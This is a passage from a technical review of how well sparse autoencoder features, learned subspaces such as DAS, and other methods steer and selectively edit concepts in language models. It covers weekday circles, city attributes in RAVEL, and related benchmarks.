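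Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Even across nine dictionaries, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. A concept missing from one dictionary may therefore still appear in another trained with a different seed.

The problem varies with the SAE's design. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs trained with the basic penalty on total feature strength than between TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features and set the rest to zero. Overlap also fell as dictionaries grew.

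Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many features reappeared in nearly all of them, and a smaller group in almost none. Removing these unstable features did less damage to reconstruction and next-token prediction than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Unstable features also responded more often to word fragments, while stable ones responded more often to phrases and broader meanings.

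Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, although the individual directions changed. We would expect this if the region has no natural axes, as may happen when a concept needs several dimensions. Steering with one of these features adds a direction that depends partly on the random seed. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the features of several runs and built a new dictionary from those that recurred most often. After some further training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE, so pooling is a practical precaution for anyone with enough compute for the extra runs.

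### Fifteen dictionaries take the same test

A feature that matters little for reconstruction might still matter for steering, and vice versa. Kendiukhov (2026), in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, measured how the dictionary affects steering. The model, AION-1, takes in images and other data from sky surveys and estimates properties such as a galaxy's brightness. One of its inputs is a map that marks where the survey's software detected an object. When Kendiukhov shifted this map by 25 pixels without changing the image, the estimated brightness of a typical galaxy fell by 79%.

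The steering task was to undo this fall by adding a vector to the activations at one layer. Kendiukhov trained 15 dictionaries of different sizes, sparsities and seeds, and built a vector from the features in each that were most selective for the correct map over the shifted one. Kendiukhov compared these vectors with a difference in means between the two conditions, a vector from principal component analysis (which finds the directions along which activations vary most), and a random direction. All the vectors had the same length.

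| Vector added | Share of the lost brightness restored |
|---|---:|
| Random direction | 13.4% |
| SAE features, worst dictionary | 26.0% |
| SAE features, median dictionary | 52.2% |
| SAE features, best dictionary | 74.7% |
| Difference in means | 64.3% |
| Principal components | 68.1–73.4% |

Every dictionary beat the random direction, so the features did carry information about the map. But 13 of the 15 did worse than the difference in means, which takes only one subtraction to compute. Three dictionaries that differed only in random seed restored 62.8%, 63.9% and 45.5%. This 18.4-point spread is larger than the gap between the median dictionary and the difference in means, so a researcher who trained only one dictionary could have reached a favorable or an unfavorable conclusion about SAEs.

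Reconstruction quality, the usual criterion for judging dictionaries, did not predict which ones would be good for steering. The dictionary with the lowest reconstruction error restored 53.5%, while the best one for steering reconstructed worse than average, and only about a tenth of its features worked.

The experiment covers one behaviour at one layer of a model that does not write text. It also suits the difference in means unusually well, because Kendiukhov could produce pairs of inputs that differ only in the map, which few concepts in language allow. The lesson about seeds doesn't depend on such pairs, since all the dictionaries were tested on the same task.

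### Bigger, nested and specialised dictionaries

These defects may arise because the dictionaries are small or badly trained. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of "atomic" features. They prove that, under certain conditions, dictionaries recover more of these features as they grow, starting with the most common. They then trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in a 4,096-feature dictionary had a match in every larger one.

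General features that had split tended to reappear in the largest dictionaries. A feature for words starting with "a", for example, got worse as the dictionary grew, then improved at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries were allowed as many active features per text as the largest. An overly tight sparsity limit may therefore cause some of the splitting.

Dorrell's analysis covers a different case from Peng and colleagues' theorem, though the two seem to conflict. The theorem is about dictionaries with fewer features than there are atoms and a well-chosen sparsity limit. Dorrell's analysis is about dictionaries with features to spare, and it implies that an ideal dictionary with unlimited features goes on splitting them until every distinct direction in the data has its own. Nobody knows how many atoms a real model has, if it has any, so it is hard to say which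 case applies.

When one concept always implies another, Peng and colleagues' theorem guarantees that a large enough dictionary has features that are active at the right times, but not that their directions are right for steering. If $a_{\text{dog}}$ and $a_{\text{lab}}$ are the true directions, a "Labrador" feature with the direction $a_{\text{lab}} - \lambda a_{\text{dog}}$ can be active on exactly the right inputs, as long as the "dog" feature is correspondingly stronger on them. But adding that direction to an activation pushes it towards Labradors and away from dogs.

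Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are designed to reduce splitting and absorption. Training requires the first few features to reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger set that includes them, and so on. A "starts with S" feature in the smallest set has to be active on "short" if that set has no "short" feature to represent the first letter instead. In their *SAEBench* tests, Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse than other designs on the usual measures but much better at separating concepts, and that this advantage grew with the size of the SAE. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, agree that nesting eases both problems but makes reconstruction somewhat worse.

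Jin and colleagues propose a different penalty, which takes the square root of the sum of each feature's squared strengths over a batch of tokens. If a concept is present at strength 1 on 100 tokens, the penalty is $\sqrt{100} = 10$ when one feature covers them all and $2\sqrt{50} \approx 14.1$ when two features cover 50 each. The ordinary penalty is 100 in both cases, so it doesn't favor keeping the concept in one feature. The new penalty applies mainly to features with similar directions, since it would otherwise merge unrelated concepts. Jin and colleagues report that it reduced splitting and absorption without harming reconstruction. Their theoretical guarantee requires a condition that held for 88% of the absorption cases they checked. A concept should be easier to suppress completely when its feature misses fewer of its occurrences, but these tests measured detection, not steering.

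The last option is to train a dictionary on the kind of text it will be used on. This should help under the frequency rule, because a concept that is rare on the web may be common in medical records. Templeton's team could not tell whether the SAE's training data or the model's mattered more, since the two were so alike. Without such training, a feature's label can also fail on the new text. In Dorrell's tests, a GPT-2 feature that responded to islands and beaches in ordinary web text responded to nested indentation in code, so its label was useless there.

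But specialised training does not guarantee good steering. Kendiukhov's dictionaries were trained only on activations from the correct and shifted maps, and most of them still steered less well than the difference in means.

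## Days of the week and other concepts that are not single directions

Steering with a dictionary can be awkward even when it contains features for every value of a concept. Adding a feature's direction moves an activation along a straight line, but the values of some concepts lie on a curve. The days of the week are the best-studied example.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for concepts that need several dimensions at once. A circle qualifies because its two coordinates depend on each other and most points on it need both. Latitude and longitude don't qualify, because they vary independently and a model can give each its own direction. Dog breeds don't qualify either. No dog is two breeds at once, so each breed can have a separate direction.

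### Finding the circle

If an SAE represented a circle with only two features, both would have to be active for nearly every point, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Engels and colleagues therefore expected an SAE to learn many features pointing at different parts of the circle, with similar directions for neighbouring parts. They grouped features by cosine similarity, reconstructed activations from one group at a time and examined the resulting shapes.

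In one group of features from a GPT-2 dictionary, the seven days of the week lie on a circle in calendar order. The group ranked ninth of 1,000 on a combined measure of how hard it is to split a group's shape into simpler parts. The researchers also found circles for months and for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral 7B. They found few other shapes they could interpret, so it is unclear how common such concepts are.

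To test whether models use the circle, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", covering every combination of seven days and seven durations. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 got 8 right, about as many as guessing would give, so a model can have the circle without being able to do the arithmetic.

The researchers then fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's token to a point on a circle. To change Monday to Friday, they moved the activation to Friday's point in the plane of the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. If the model uses the circle, it should now complete "Two days from Monday is" with "Sunday". In the early layers of Mistral and Llama, this edit had almost as much effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt containing the new day.

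The plane from the SAE features worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the activations. At layer 8 of Mistral, the edit made the new answer about 7 times as likely as the old one on average with the SAE plane, and about 13 times with the fitted plane. Two layers earlier, the layer-8 SAE plane still worked, but the fitted one had no effect.

This is good evidence that the model stores the day of the week on the circle. It is weaker evidence for fine control, because averaging the rest of the activation erases whatever else the model had stored at that token. It also doesn't show that the model adds days by rotating around the circle. If the model added this way, "four months after November" should be no harder than "four months after January". *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B got every month problem right when the answer fell within the same year, but only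 55% when it fell in the next year, and argues that the model uses ordinary base-10 addition.

### Why a push misses the next day

Suppose Monday is at $(1, 0)$ on a circle of radius 1, and Tuesday is a seventh of the way round, at about $(0.62, 0.78)$. Suppose also that each day has a feature whose direction runs from the centre to that day, and that we start from a Monday activation.

| Edit | Angle | Distance from centre |
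|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0° | 1 |
| Add Monday's direction | 0° | 2 |
| Add Tuesday's direction | 26° | 1.8 |
| Add three times Tuesday's direction | 39° | 3.7 |
| Add Tuesday's direction and subtract Monday's | 51° (Tuesday) | 1 |

Adding Monday's direction to an activation for Monday moves it outside the circle without changing its angle. Adding Tuesday's direction instead brings the angle closer to Tuesday's without ever reaching it, and the more is added, the further the activation moves from the circle.

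A large push may still work if later layers respond only to the angle. Engels and colleagues tested points from the centre out to twice the natural radius at one layer of Mistral, and the model's answer depended on the angle. Adding a little over 2.25 times Tuesday's direction would bring all seven days closer to Tuesday's angle than to any other day's, but it would also put five of them outside the tested range.

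The last edit in the table works because it removes Monday as well as adding Tuesday. With features, that takes two clamps, one for each day. But the same vector does not move every day forward by one. Adding it to Thursday turns the activation back towards Wednesday. Moving every day forward requires a rotation, which shifts each day by a different vector. An edit computed from the feature code can do this by finding which day's feature is on, turning it off and turning on the next day's.

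In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues compared steering along straight and curved paths in Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the activations for each answer, fitted a smooth curve through the averages and moved an activation from one day to another in 50 steps. Along the curve, the model's answer passed through the days in order. Along a straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle the model sometimes gave an unrelated word a higher probability than any day.

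The researchers also measured how far the output probabilities strayed from the model's probabilities on ordinary prompts. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line; for people's ages, the totals were 5.21 and 13.49. Both paths end at the same activation, so the curve improves only the points in between. This improvement matters more for a graded quantity like age than for weekdays, where one rarely wants a value between two days. Wurgaft's team fitted the curve to labelled examples, without using SAE features.

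### Features that tile a curve

The circle is one example of a manifold, a smooth curve or surface within activation space. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of features spans the space that contains the curve, and the whole group is active at every point. In tiling, each feature responds to one stretch of the curve, much as a place cell in an animal's brain responds to one part of a room. These stretches may hardly overlap, or several redundant features may cover each one, which the researchers call dilution.

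The first experiment used artificial activations built from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, with four shapes present at a time. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) came closest to capturing the shapes when they could use about four features per input. With fewer, they used the same features to represent unrelated shapes, and with many more, the representation became diluted.

They trained SAEs of five designs on Llama 3.1 8B and counted how many features it took to reconstruct concepts such as colour, temperature and weekday. The reconstructions kept improving well past the number of dimensions that each concept's shape occupies, which indicates dilution. For calendar years, some features fired on years ending in a particular digit, and others tracked the decade. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Claude 3.5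 Haiku, where families of features divide up a curve that represents the number of characters in a line of text.

The dictionary does contain the information about the day or year, but it is spread over features that someone has to find and edit together. Bhalla and colleagues looked for such groups by recording which features were on for each token and fitting a model of how strongly the two features in each pair tend to be on together or separately. This separated the features for colours, days and temperatures well, while grouping them by the similarity of their directions, as Engels's team had done, did not. However, the comparison covered only three features per concept, and grouping by direction did find the weekday circle in two other models. The new method also found a group nobody had been looking for, which tracked the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

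Bhalla and colleagues claim that many negative results about SAEs come from reading features as single directions. They suggest that dictionaries trained with different seeds may cover the same curve with different features, and that steering with one of these features pushes the activation off the curve. The claim about steering is plausible, but their experiments do not test it, because they steered by moving between average activations and did not compare single features to groups. Curves also can't explain every failure. They do not explain why a dictionary lacks a feature for a London borough, and they probably don't explain why most of Kendiukhov's dictionaries perform worse than a difference in means, which also moves activations in a straight line.

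### Regions with their own directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, do without a dictionary of global directions. Their method, a mixture of factor analysers, describes activation space as thousands of overlapping clouds. Each cloud, or region, has a centre $\mu_k$ and a few local directions, the columns of $W_k$, along which its activations mostly vary. An activation in region $k$ is then approximately

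$$x \approx \mu_k + W_k z,$$

where $z$ gives its position within the region. The researchers fitted between 1,000 and 32,000 regions, with ten local directions each, to 100 million activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The training needs no labels.

There are two ways to steer with a region. One moves the activation part of the way to the centre, and the other adds a local offset $v$:

$$x_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\mu_k \qquad \text{or} \qquad x_{\text{new}} = x + W_k v .$$

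In one region of Llama's activation space, moving to the centre made words for genres of fiction, such as "thriller" and "sitcom", more likely. Moving along one local direction made words about television more likely, and moving along another did the same for words about detectives and spies.

Unlike adding a vector, moving towards a centre has the drawback of shrinking the difference between any two activations by the factor $1-\alpha$. Moving halfway to a centre would leave the terrier and the poodle from the worked example half as far apart. Everything else the activation represents shrinks in the same way.

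Shafran and colleagues compared the regions' centres with SAE features by using each to steer continuations of "I think that". A language model rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency, and the researchers combined the two ratings and kept the best steering strength for each region or feature. The median score for regions was roughly double that for SAE features in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, where results were weaker at the earlier of the two layers. Regions also scored higher than differences in means in most settings, but prompting and ReFT-r1, a steering vector trained on labelled examples, scored higher than all three.

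The regions' gains came from the concept ratings, and their fluency was usually somewhat lower. At the later Gemma layer, fluency was between 0.85 and 0.90 for regions and 1.00 for SAE features, as one might expect from an edit that overwrites part of the activation. The average advantage may also be smaller than the difference in medians. In a preliminary trial at that layer, regions averaged 0.24 and SAE features 0.195, with each method using the edit that suited it better. When the researchers added the centres as vectors instead of moving towards them, the regions' average fell to 0.124, so a centre's usefulness seems to come from its location.

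*Through the LENS* (2026) reports that regions also steered better than an SAE and a difference in means at one layer of LLaVA-1.5, a model that takes images and text. But regions also have coverage problems, because an activation unlike anything in the training data is still assigned to some region, even if none fits it well.

### Rescue or replacement

If tiling is the main problem with feature steering, editing groups of features should fix it. The best evidence for this is the SAE plane for weekdays, which came from a group of features and worked almost as well as a directly fitted plane. But the researchers used the SAE only to get the plane. They placed the days in it using labelled prompts and never set the strengths of individual features.

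Larger tests are less encouraging. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, started from methods that already steer with many features, and replaced some of the features with close neighbours of the highest-ranked ones. Success rates rose in all 24 comparisons, but typically by only about one percentage point and never by more than 4.5. This shows that steering with similar features together can help, though the tasks, such as making text less toxic, were not chosen to involve concepts with a curved shape.

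*MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on four models, using concepts with many values: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. The researchers drew random points from each method's representation of a concept, moved activations towards those points and checked whether the resulting text mentioned the concept and covered its range. Flat spaces centred on the concept's average activation steered more reliably than single directions or flat spaces through the origin, mostly because of the centre rather than the choice of directions. Fitted curves were competitive for days and years, the only two concepts with an order. No method consistently beat prompting.

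The groups of SAE features in this benchmark had no centre, so we can't tell from their results whether the features themselves were at fault. Drawing random strengths also produces negative values and combinations that never occur in real feature codes. A fairer test would give every method the same centre and strength, and vary only what it uses to move around that centre: SAE features set to values seen on real inputs, a region's local directions, a fitted curve, or random directions. If the SAE group matched the curve and beat the random directions, that would be evidence that groups of SAE features can work when given a centre. If random directions did equally well, the centre would explain the success and the SAE would be unnecessary.

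The group of features would also have to be identified from their activity alone, because anyone with labels for all the days can fit the curve directly. The edit should change Monday to Tuesday without affecting the time or place mentioned in the same sentence, but none of these experiments measured such side effects.

Concepts that lie along a single direction would make a useful control. If curvature makes feature steering brittle, editing groups of SAE features should help much more with weekdays than with these concepts. *Curveball Steering* (2026) found a similar pattern for a method that steers along a curved path. The method improved most on straight steering where the activations were most curved. Nobody has yet shown this pattern for groups of SAE features.

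## Changing a city's country without changing its continent

An edit that changes Monday to Tuesday is of little use if it also changes the place mentioned in the same sentence. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for such side effects. The task is to change one attribute of an entity in the model's activations and leave its other attributes unchanged. The entities are cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. A city's attributes are its country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

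### Swapping part of Paris for part of Tokyo

Suppose we want to change the continent a model assigns to Paris. We run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and store its activation at "Tokyo". Then we run it on "Paris is in the continent of" and, at "Paris", replace the part of the activation that we think carries the continent with the same part of the Tokyo activation. If we chose the right part, the model should answer "Asia". We then make the same swap in "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French". If it is "Japanese", the part we swapped also carries the language.

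This operation is an interchange intervention. It doesn't require choosing a steering strength, because the new value comes from a real activation. That makes it an easier test than most feature steering.

Let $A$ be the attribute we want to change and $B$ any other attribute. Over many pairs of cities, with Paris and Tokyo standing for the pair, the scores are

$$\text{Cause}(A) = \Pr(\text{answer} = A_{\text{Tokyo}} \mid \text{the prompt asks for } A),$$

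$$\text{Iso}(A) = \operatorname*{mean}_{B \neq A}\ \Pr(\text{answer} = B_{\text{Paris}} \mid \text{the prompt asks for } B),$$

$$\text{Disentangle}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{Cause}(A) + \text{Iso}(A)\big).$$

An edit that does nothing has an isolation score near 100% and a cause score near 0, so its disentangle score is about 50%. An edit that changes every attribute at once can have a high cause score but has an isolation score near 0, so it can also score up to about 50%. A disentangle score near 50% is therefore not evidence that the edit separates the attributes.

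### Learning which part to swap

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the part to swap from examples. It looks for $k$ directions at right angles to one another, which form the rows of a matrix $W$. The part of an activation $h$ that lies in their subspace is $W^\top W h$, so the swap is

$$h_{\text{new}} = (I - W^\top W)\,h_{\text{Paris}} + W^\top W\,h_{\text{Tokyo}} .$$

Training starts from random directions. For each pair of prompts, DAS makes the swap, runs the remaining layers, and adjusts $W$ by gradient descent so that "Asia" becomes more likely. The model's own weights stay fixed. Unlike SAE training, which needs no labels, DAS needs the right answer for every training pair.

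This objective does not penalize changes to the other attributes. If the first coordinate of an activation encoded the continent and the second encoded the language, swapping both would change the continent just as well as swapping the first alone. Huang and colleagues therefore proposed multi-task DAS, which also trains on prompts about the other attributes and penalizes any change in the answers to those prompts.

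The researchers tried DAS subspaces of 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 dimensions in activations of 4,096 dimensions, and 512 or 2,048 worked best for most attributes. A DAS edit can therefore change far more of the activation than clamping one feature does.

The SAEs used for comparison had 16,384 features and were trained on Wikipedia sentences about each kind of entity. A linear classifier selected the features that best predicted an attribute. The edit swapped those features without adding the reconstruction error back.

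### What the swaps achieved in Llama2-7B

Huang's team tested each method on entities absent from its training data and, separately, on prompt wordings absent from that data. The table gives disentangle scores averaged over all five kinds of entity.

| Edit | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Swap the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Swap selected SAE features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Swap the DAS subspace | 56.5% | 57.3% |
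| Swap the multi-task DAS subspace | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The SAE score is about what an edit that does nothing would get. The separate scores for new cities show how the methods fail.

| Edit | Country changed | Other attributes kept | Language changed | Other attributes kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SAE features | 70.0% | 40.4% | 5.0% | 91.8% |
| DAS | 83.8% | 30.1% | 74.0% | 36.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 65.6% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 86.4% |

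The SAE edit for country changed too much, and the one for language did almost nothing. Ordinary DAS was good at changing the chosen attribute but usually changed others with it. Multi-task DAS left most of the others unchanged but changed the chosen one less often.

The comparison favours DAS because it trains on the outcome the benchmark measures. The classifier chose SAE features based on what they predict, rather than on the effect of editing them. So we can't tell from these results whether the dictionary lacked suitable features or the classifier picked the wrong ones.

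The overall averages also include some nearly impossible tasks. For verbs it had not seen, DAS changed the past tense 92.0% of the time but kept the other attributes only 11.9% of the time. Multi-task DAS kept the other attributes 88.4% of the time but changed the past tense only 1.2% of the time. A verb's past tense depends on which verb it is, so it is hard to see how a model could store "sang" separately from the verb "sing". On cities alone, multi-task DAS scored 73.4% for new entities.

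### Attributes that stayed together

Some pairs of city attributes, such as country and language or latitude and longitude, were hard to separate under all five supervised methods. Language and continent could be separated. The methods included DAS, multi-task DAS and methods that select individual neurons (here, single coordinates of the activation).

None of these five methods uses a dictionary, so a poor dictionary can't explain their failures. The methods also have different training objectives but failed on the same pairs, which suggests that the limit lies in how Llama2-7B represents the attributes. However, every method edited only a single layer, at the last token of the city's name, and swapped either a linear subspace or a set of neurons. The model might still represent the attributes separately at other tokens, or in a form that a linear swap cannot isolate.

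The layer at which an edit is made also matters. Editing the multi-task DAS subspace for country began to change the country reliably at layer 8, but the isolation score there was only about 50%. By layer 16 it had risen to about 80%. An edit at an early layer may therefore have side effects that the same kind of edit avoids at a later layer.

Latitude and longitude are the more surprising pair, because they are only weakly correlated. Huang and colleagues chose them partly for that reason and because both are numbers. Evidently, a model may not store two attributes separately even when they are independent in the world.

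The average scores partly hide this failure. Multi-task DAS had an isolation score of 91.4% for latitude on new cities, but that is a mean over five other attributes, so longitude could have been wrong as often as 43% of the time.

Other links come from the wording of the answers. Many time zone names, such as "Asia/Shanghai", begin with the continent. An edit that makes the model output "Asia" when asked for the continent is therefore likely to change its time zone answer too, however the model represents the two attributes internally.

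### When a side effect is a correct inference

If Paris were in Japan, it would be in Asia. RAVEL counts "Asia" as an error when the edit was meant to change only the country, so a model would score lower for correctly inferring the continent from the new country.

Researchers call such knock-on changes ripple effects. They matter in model editing, which changes the facts a model has learned. Two model-editing benchmarks, MQuAKE and RippleEdits, account for what one attribute implies about another. Someone who wants a model to write a story in which Paris is a Japanese city will want the continent to change, while someone correcting a single wrong entry will not want the edit to spread to unrelated facts.

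It seems wrong to treat all side effects of steering alike. A city's country implies its continent, so if steering changes the country, a change in continent may be sound reasoning. A city's country makes some languages much more likely than others but doesn't determine which one its residents speak. People in a French-speaking city would still speak French the day after it became part of Japan. Latitude implies nothing about longitude, so if steering latitude also changes longitude, that change is an error.

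We also can't tell from RAVEL's scores how a side effect came about. If the language changes along with the country, the swap may have copied the language directly, or later layers may have derived it from the new country. We could distinguish the two with a city whose language is unusual for its country, such as Montreal. Suppose we replace the country part of Tokyo's representation with Montreal's. If the model then gives French as Tokyo's language, the swap has copied Montreal's language. If it gives English, the model has probably derived the language from Canada.

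RAVEL is still a reasonable test of whether an edit *can* change one fact alone. A better score for judging whether a steered model behaves sensibly would separately report changes that the edit implies, changes that it makes likely, and unrelated changes.

### Forty cities in GPT-2

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tested SAEs on an easier version of the task. They kept only two attributes, country and continent, and only the 40 single-token cities for which GPT-2 correctly gave both. They selected the features to swap by their effects, training a mask until the swap produced the right answers.

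At layer 1, DAS scored about 95%. OpenAI's SAE, the best of four publicly available SAEs, scored 73%, and the other three scored between 43% and 59%. Swapping a learned set of neurons scored 71% or 72%, depending on which attribute was the target. At layer 5, the OpenAI SAE scored slightly lower than the neurons.

The neurons were a weak baseline. To change the country, the mask swapped 89% of them. The country changed in 96% of cases, but the continent was right in only 46%. To change the continent, the mask swapped 12% of them, and the country was right in 97% of cases and the continent in 48%. We would expect nearly the same scores from swapping every neuron in the first case and none in the second, if almost half the pairs of cities share a continent. The OpenAI SAE had almost the same pattern, so its 73% is weak evidence that its features separated country from continent.

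Some SAEs also damaged the model before any edit. When Chaudhary and Geiger replaced GPT-2's layer 1 activation with one SAE's reconstruction, the model got almost every city wrong. With the OpenAI SAE's reconstruction, it still got 95% right, so lost knowledge can't explain why that SAE did so much worse than DAS.

The DAS result shows that a linear edit to GPT-2's activations can change a city's country without changing its continent, even though the country implies the continent. A model therefore doesn't have to store logically linked facts together. Memorization may explain part of DAS's success, because the training and test pairs came from the same 40 cities.

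### Larger dictionaries and a stricter comparison

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues ran a version of RAVEL on their suite of more than 200 SAEs. They used three attributes each for cities and Nobel laureates and again learned a mask over the features. Matryoshka SAEs did best. For comparison, a combination of multi-task DAS and a learned mask reached 87%.

Scores tended to rise with the number of features active per token, and the best results came with more than 400, well above the usual 20 to 200. Karvonen's team suggest that a very sparse code forces several concepts into one feature. If so, the sparsity that makes features easy to interpret may make them worse for selective editing.

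Adding the reconstruction error back also often lowered the disentangle score by about two percentage points. This may be because the error for Paris still carries some information about France, which works against the edit.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) ask the same question more generally in *MIB*. In one track of their benchmark, researchers write a simple algorithm for a task and pick one of its variables, such as the continent of a city. They then look for features in the network that play the same role as that variable. The score is the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the one the algorithm would give with the new value.

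In the city task, half of the prompts ask for the attribute that the swap targets and half ask for a different one, so an edit that does nothing scores about 50% or a little more. The SAEs came from two large public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. Mueller and colleagues chose features with a learned mask and kept the reconstruction error. The table gives each method's score at its best layer. Its last row comes from a 2025 competition on the same benchmark, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025).

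| Edit | Gemma 2 2B: continent | Country | Language | Llama 3.1 8B: continent | Country | Language |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole activation | 62% | 57% | 56% | 62% | 53% | 57% |
| SAE features | 72% | 56% | 59% | 72% | 57% | 57% |
| Neurons | 71% | 65% | 58% | 80% | 59% | 64% |
| DAS | 85% | 67% | 70% | 83% | 64% | 70% |
| DAS with a non-linear step | – | – | – | 89% | 79% | 79% |

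SAE features were useful for changing a city's continent, but for changing its country they were hardly better than swapping the whole activation. Because the mask was trained on the right outcomes and the error was kept, two of the possible explanations for the poor 2024 results don't apply here. Overall, the features were no better than neurons on this task or on the benchmark's other tasks. When the variable was the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, the best scores in Gemma were 93% for DAS, 84% for neurons and 65% for SAE features.

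The last row casts some doubt on the claim that the limit comes from the model. One team added a non-linear function to DAS and raised the score for country in Llama from 64% to 79%, so ordinary DAS had not reached the highest possible score. But the organisers warn that a flexible enough non-linear method can find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't use, so part of the gain may come from what the method learned rather than from the model.

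For two-digit addition, the variable was the carried 1. Every method did badly in Gemma, and DAS did only somewhat better in Llama, at 65%. Mueller's team suggest that the models may have no such variable. DAS seemed to find it in Llama on one set of test pairs where the carry always changed together with the tens digit of the answer, but it failed on random pairs, where the two could change separately. In city experiments too, a method can score well with a subspace for the wrong attribute if two attributes nearly always change together in the training pairs.

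### Why the scores don't form a trend

DAS or a closely related method scored about 60% on Llama2-7B in 2024, 95% on GPT-2 and 87% in *SAEBench*. These figures don't show which model separates facts best, because the tests differ in several ways.

| Test | What the edit had to separate | How researchers chose SAE features | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Four to six attributes of five kinds of entity | Classifier | Dropped |
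| Chaudhary and Geiger | Country and continent of 40 cities | Learned mask | Dropped |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Three attributes of cities and of Nobel laureates | Learned mask | Dropped |
| Mueller and colleagues | Country, continent and language of cities | Learned mask | Kept |

Comparisons within one test are safer. In all four, supervised subspaces beat SAE features by a wide margin.

### Newer methods in 2026

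Some of that margin may come from how SAEs compute their codes. An ordinary encoder computes every feature's strength in one pass, so a feature can activate merely because its direction overlaps with another feature's. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the encoder with a procedure that revises the code repeatedly. Once one feature accounts for part of the activation, the procedure attributes less of that part to overlapping features.

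On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the BeFOND method beat every SAE it was compared with on RAVEL, including a Matryoshka SAE. It also kept improving as the dictionary grew from about 16,000 to 524,000 features, while the others levelled off. So at least part of the earlier failure came from the SAEs and not from the model. The comparison covered only dictionary methods, so it doesn't show how much of the gap to DAS BeFOND closes.

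*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) kept the supervised subspace but used no labelled answers. The researcher lists the possible answers and states a rule for how a swap should change the model's answer. For cities, the model should give Tokyo's answer if the prompt asks for the target attribute and otherwise keep its answer for Paris. The training targets are the model's own probabilities for the listed answers.

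This worked about as well as DAS on multiple-choice questions when both had the same data and training time. On RAVEL, it did worse than DAS for every model and attribute tested, though it beat the other published methods in all but one case. Muratore and Mathis attribute the shortfall to the model's probabilities, which are spread thinly over the many possible answers in this task and so make poor targets.

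Muratore and Mathis's method can also work without a second prompt. RAVEL takes the new value from a real Tokyo activation, but someone steering a model often has only a description of the answer they want. They trained a small controller to turn a requested answer into an edit within the learned subspace. In Gemma 2 2B, the model gave the requested answer 94.8% of the time on multiple-choice questions. For the carry in addition, the figure was 63.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. They did not test the controller on cities, where it would also have to keep the other attributes unchanged.

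## Changing tense, voice, sentiment or topic one at a time

Ordinary feature steering doesn't copy a real activation as RAVEL's swaps do, so it is less clear what else will change. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four concepts that can combine freely in a sentence: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). Unlike a city's country, which implies its continent, a sentence's tense doesn't imply its sentiment, so there is no logical reason for an edit to one to change the other.

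### Four concepts with known labels

The researchers wrote a grammar that generates sentences with the correct labels for all four concepts. It produced about 382,000 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. They could also repeat some sentences to make two values, such as science and positive sentiment, occur together more often than they would by chance. They trained several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B and compared them with linear probes.

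If science and positive sentiment always coincide in the training data, an SAE might learn one feature for both. The probes identified concepts about equally well when the correlation between concepts was 0.5 or lower, and less well above that. Sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from the differences between pairs of activations, did not get worse even at a correlation of 1.

Mueller's team trained classifiers to predict each concept from the whole feature code and recorded how much each feature contributed. A feature scored 1 if it helped to predict only one concept and 0 if it helped equally with all of them. Most features scored high, so a typical feature tracks one concept. It tracks only part of that concept, though, because the reverse score, which is high when a concept depends on only one feature, was low. Classifiers typically kept improving until they used about ten features,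 and with basic ReLU SAEs they improved beyond that.

### What one edit did to the other concepts
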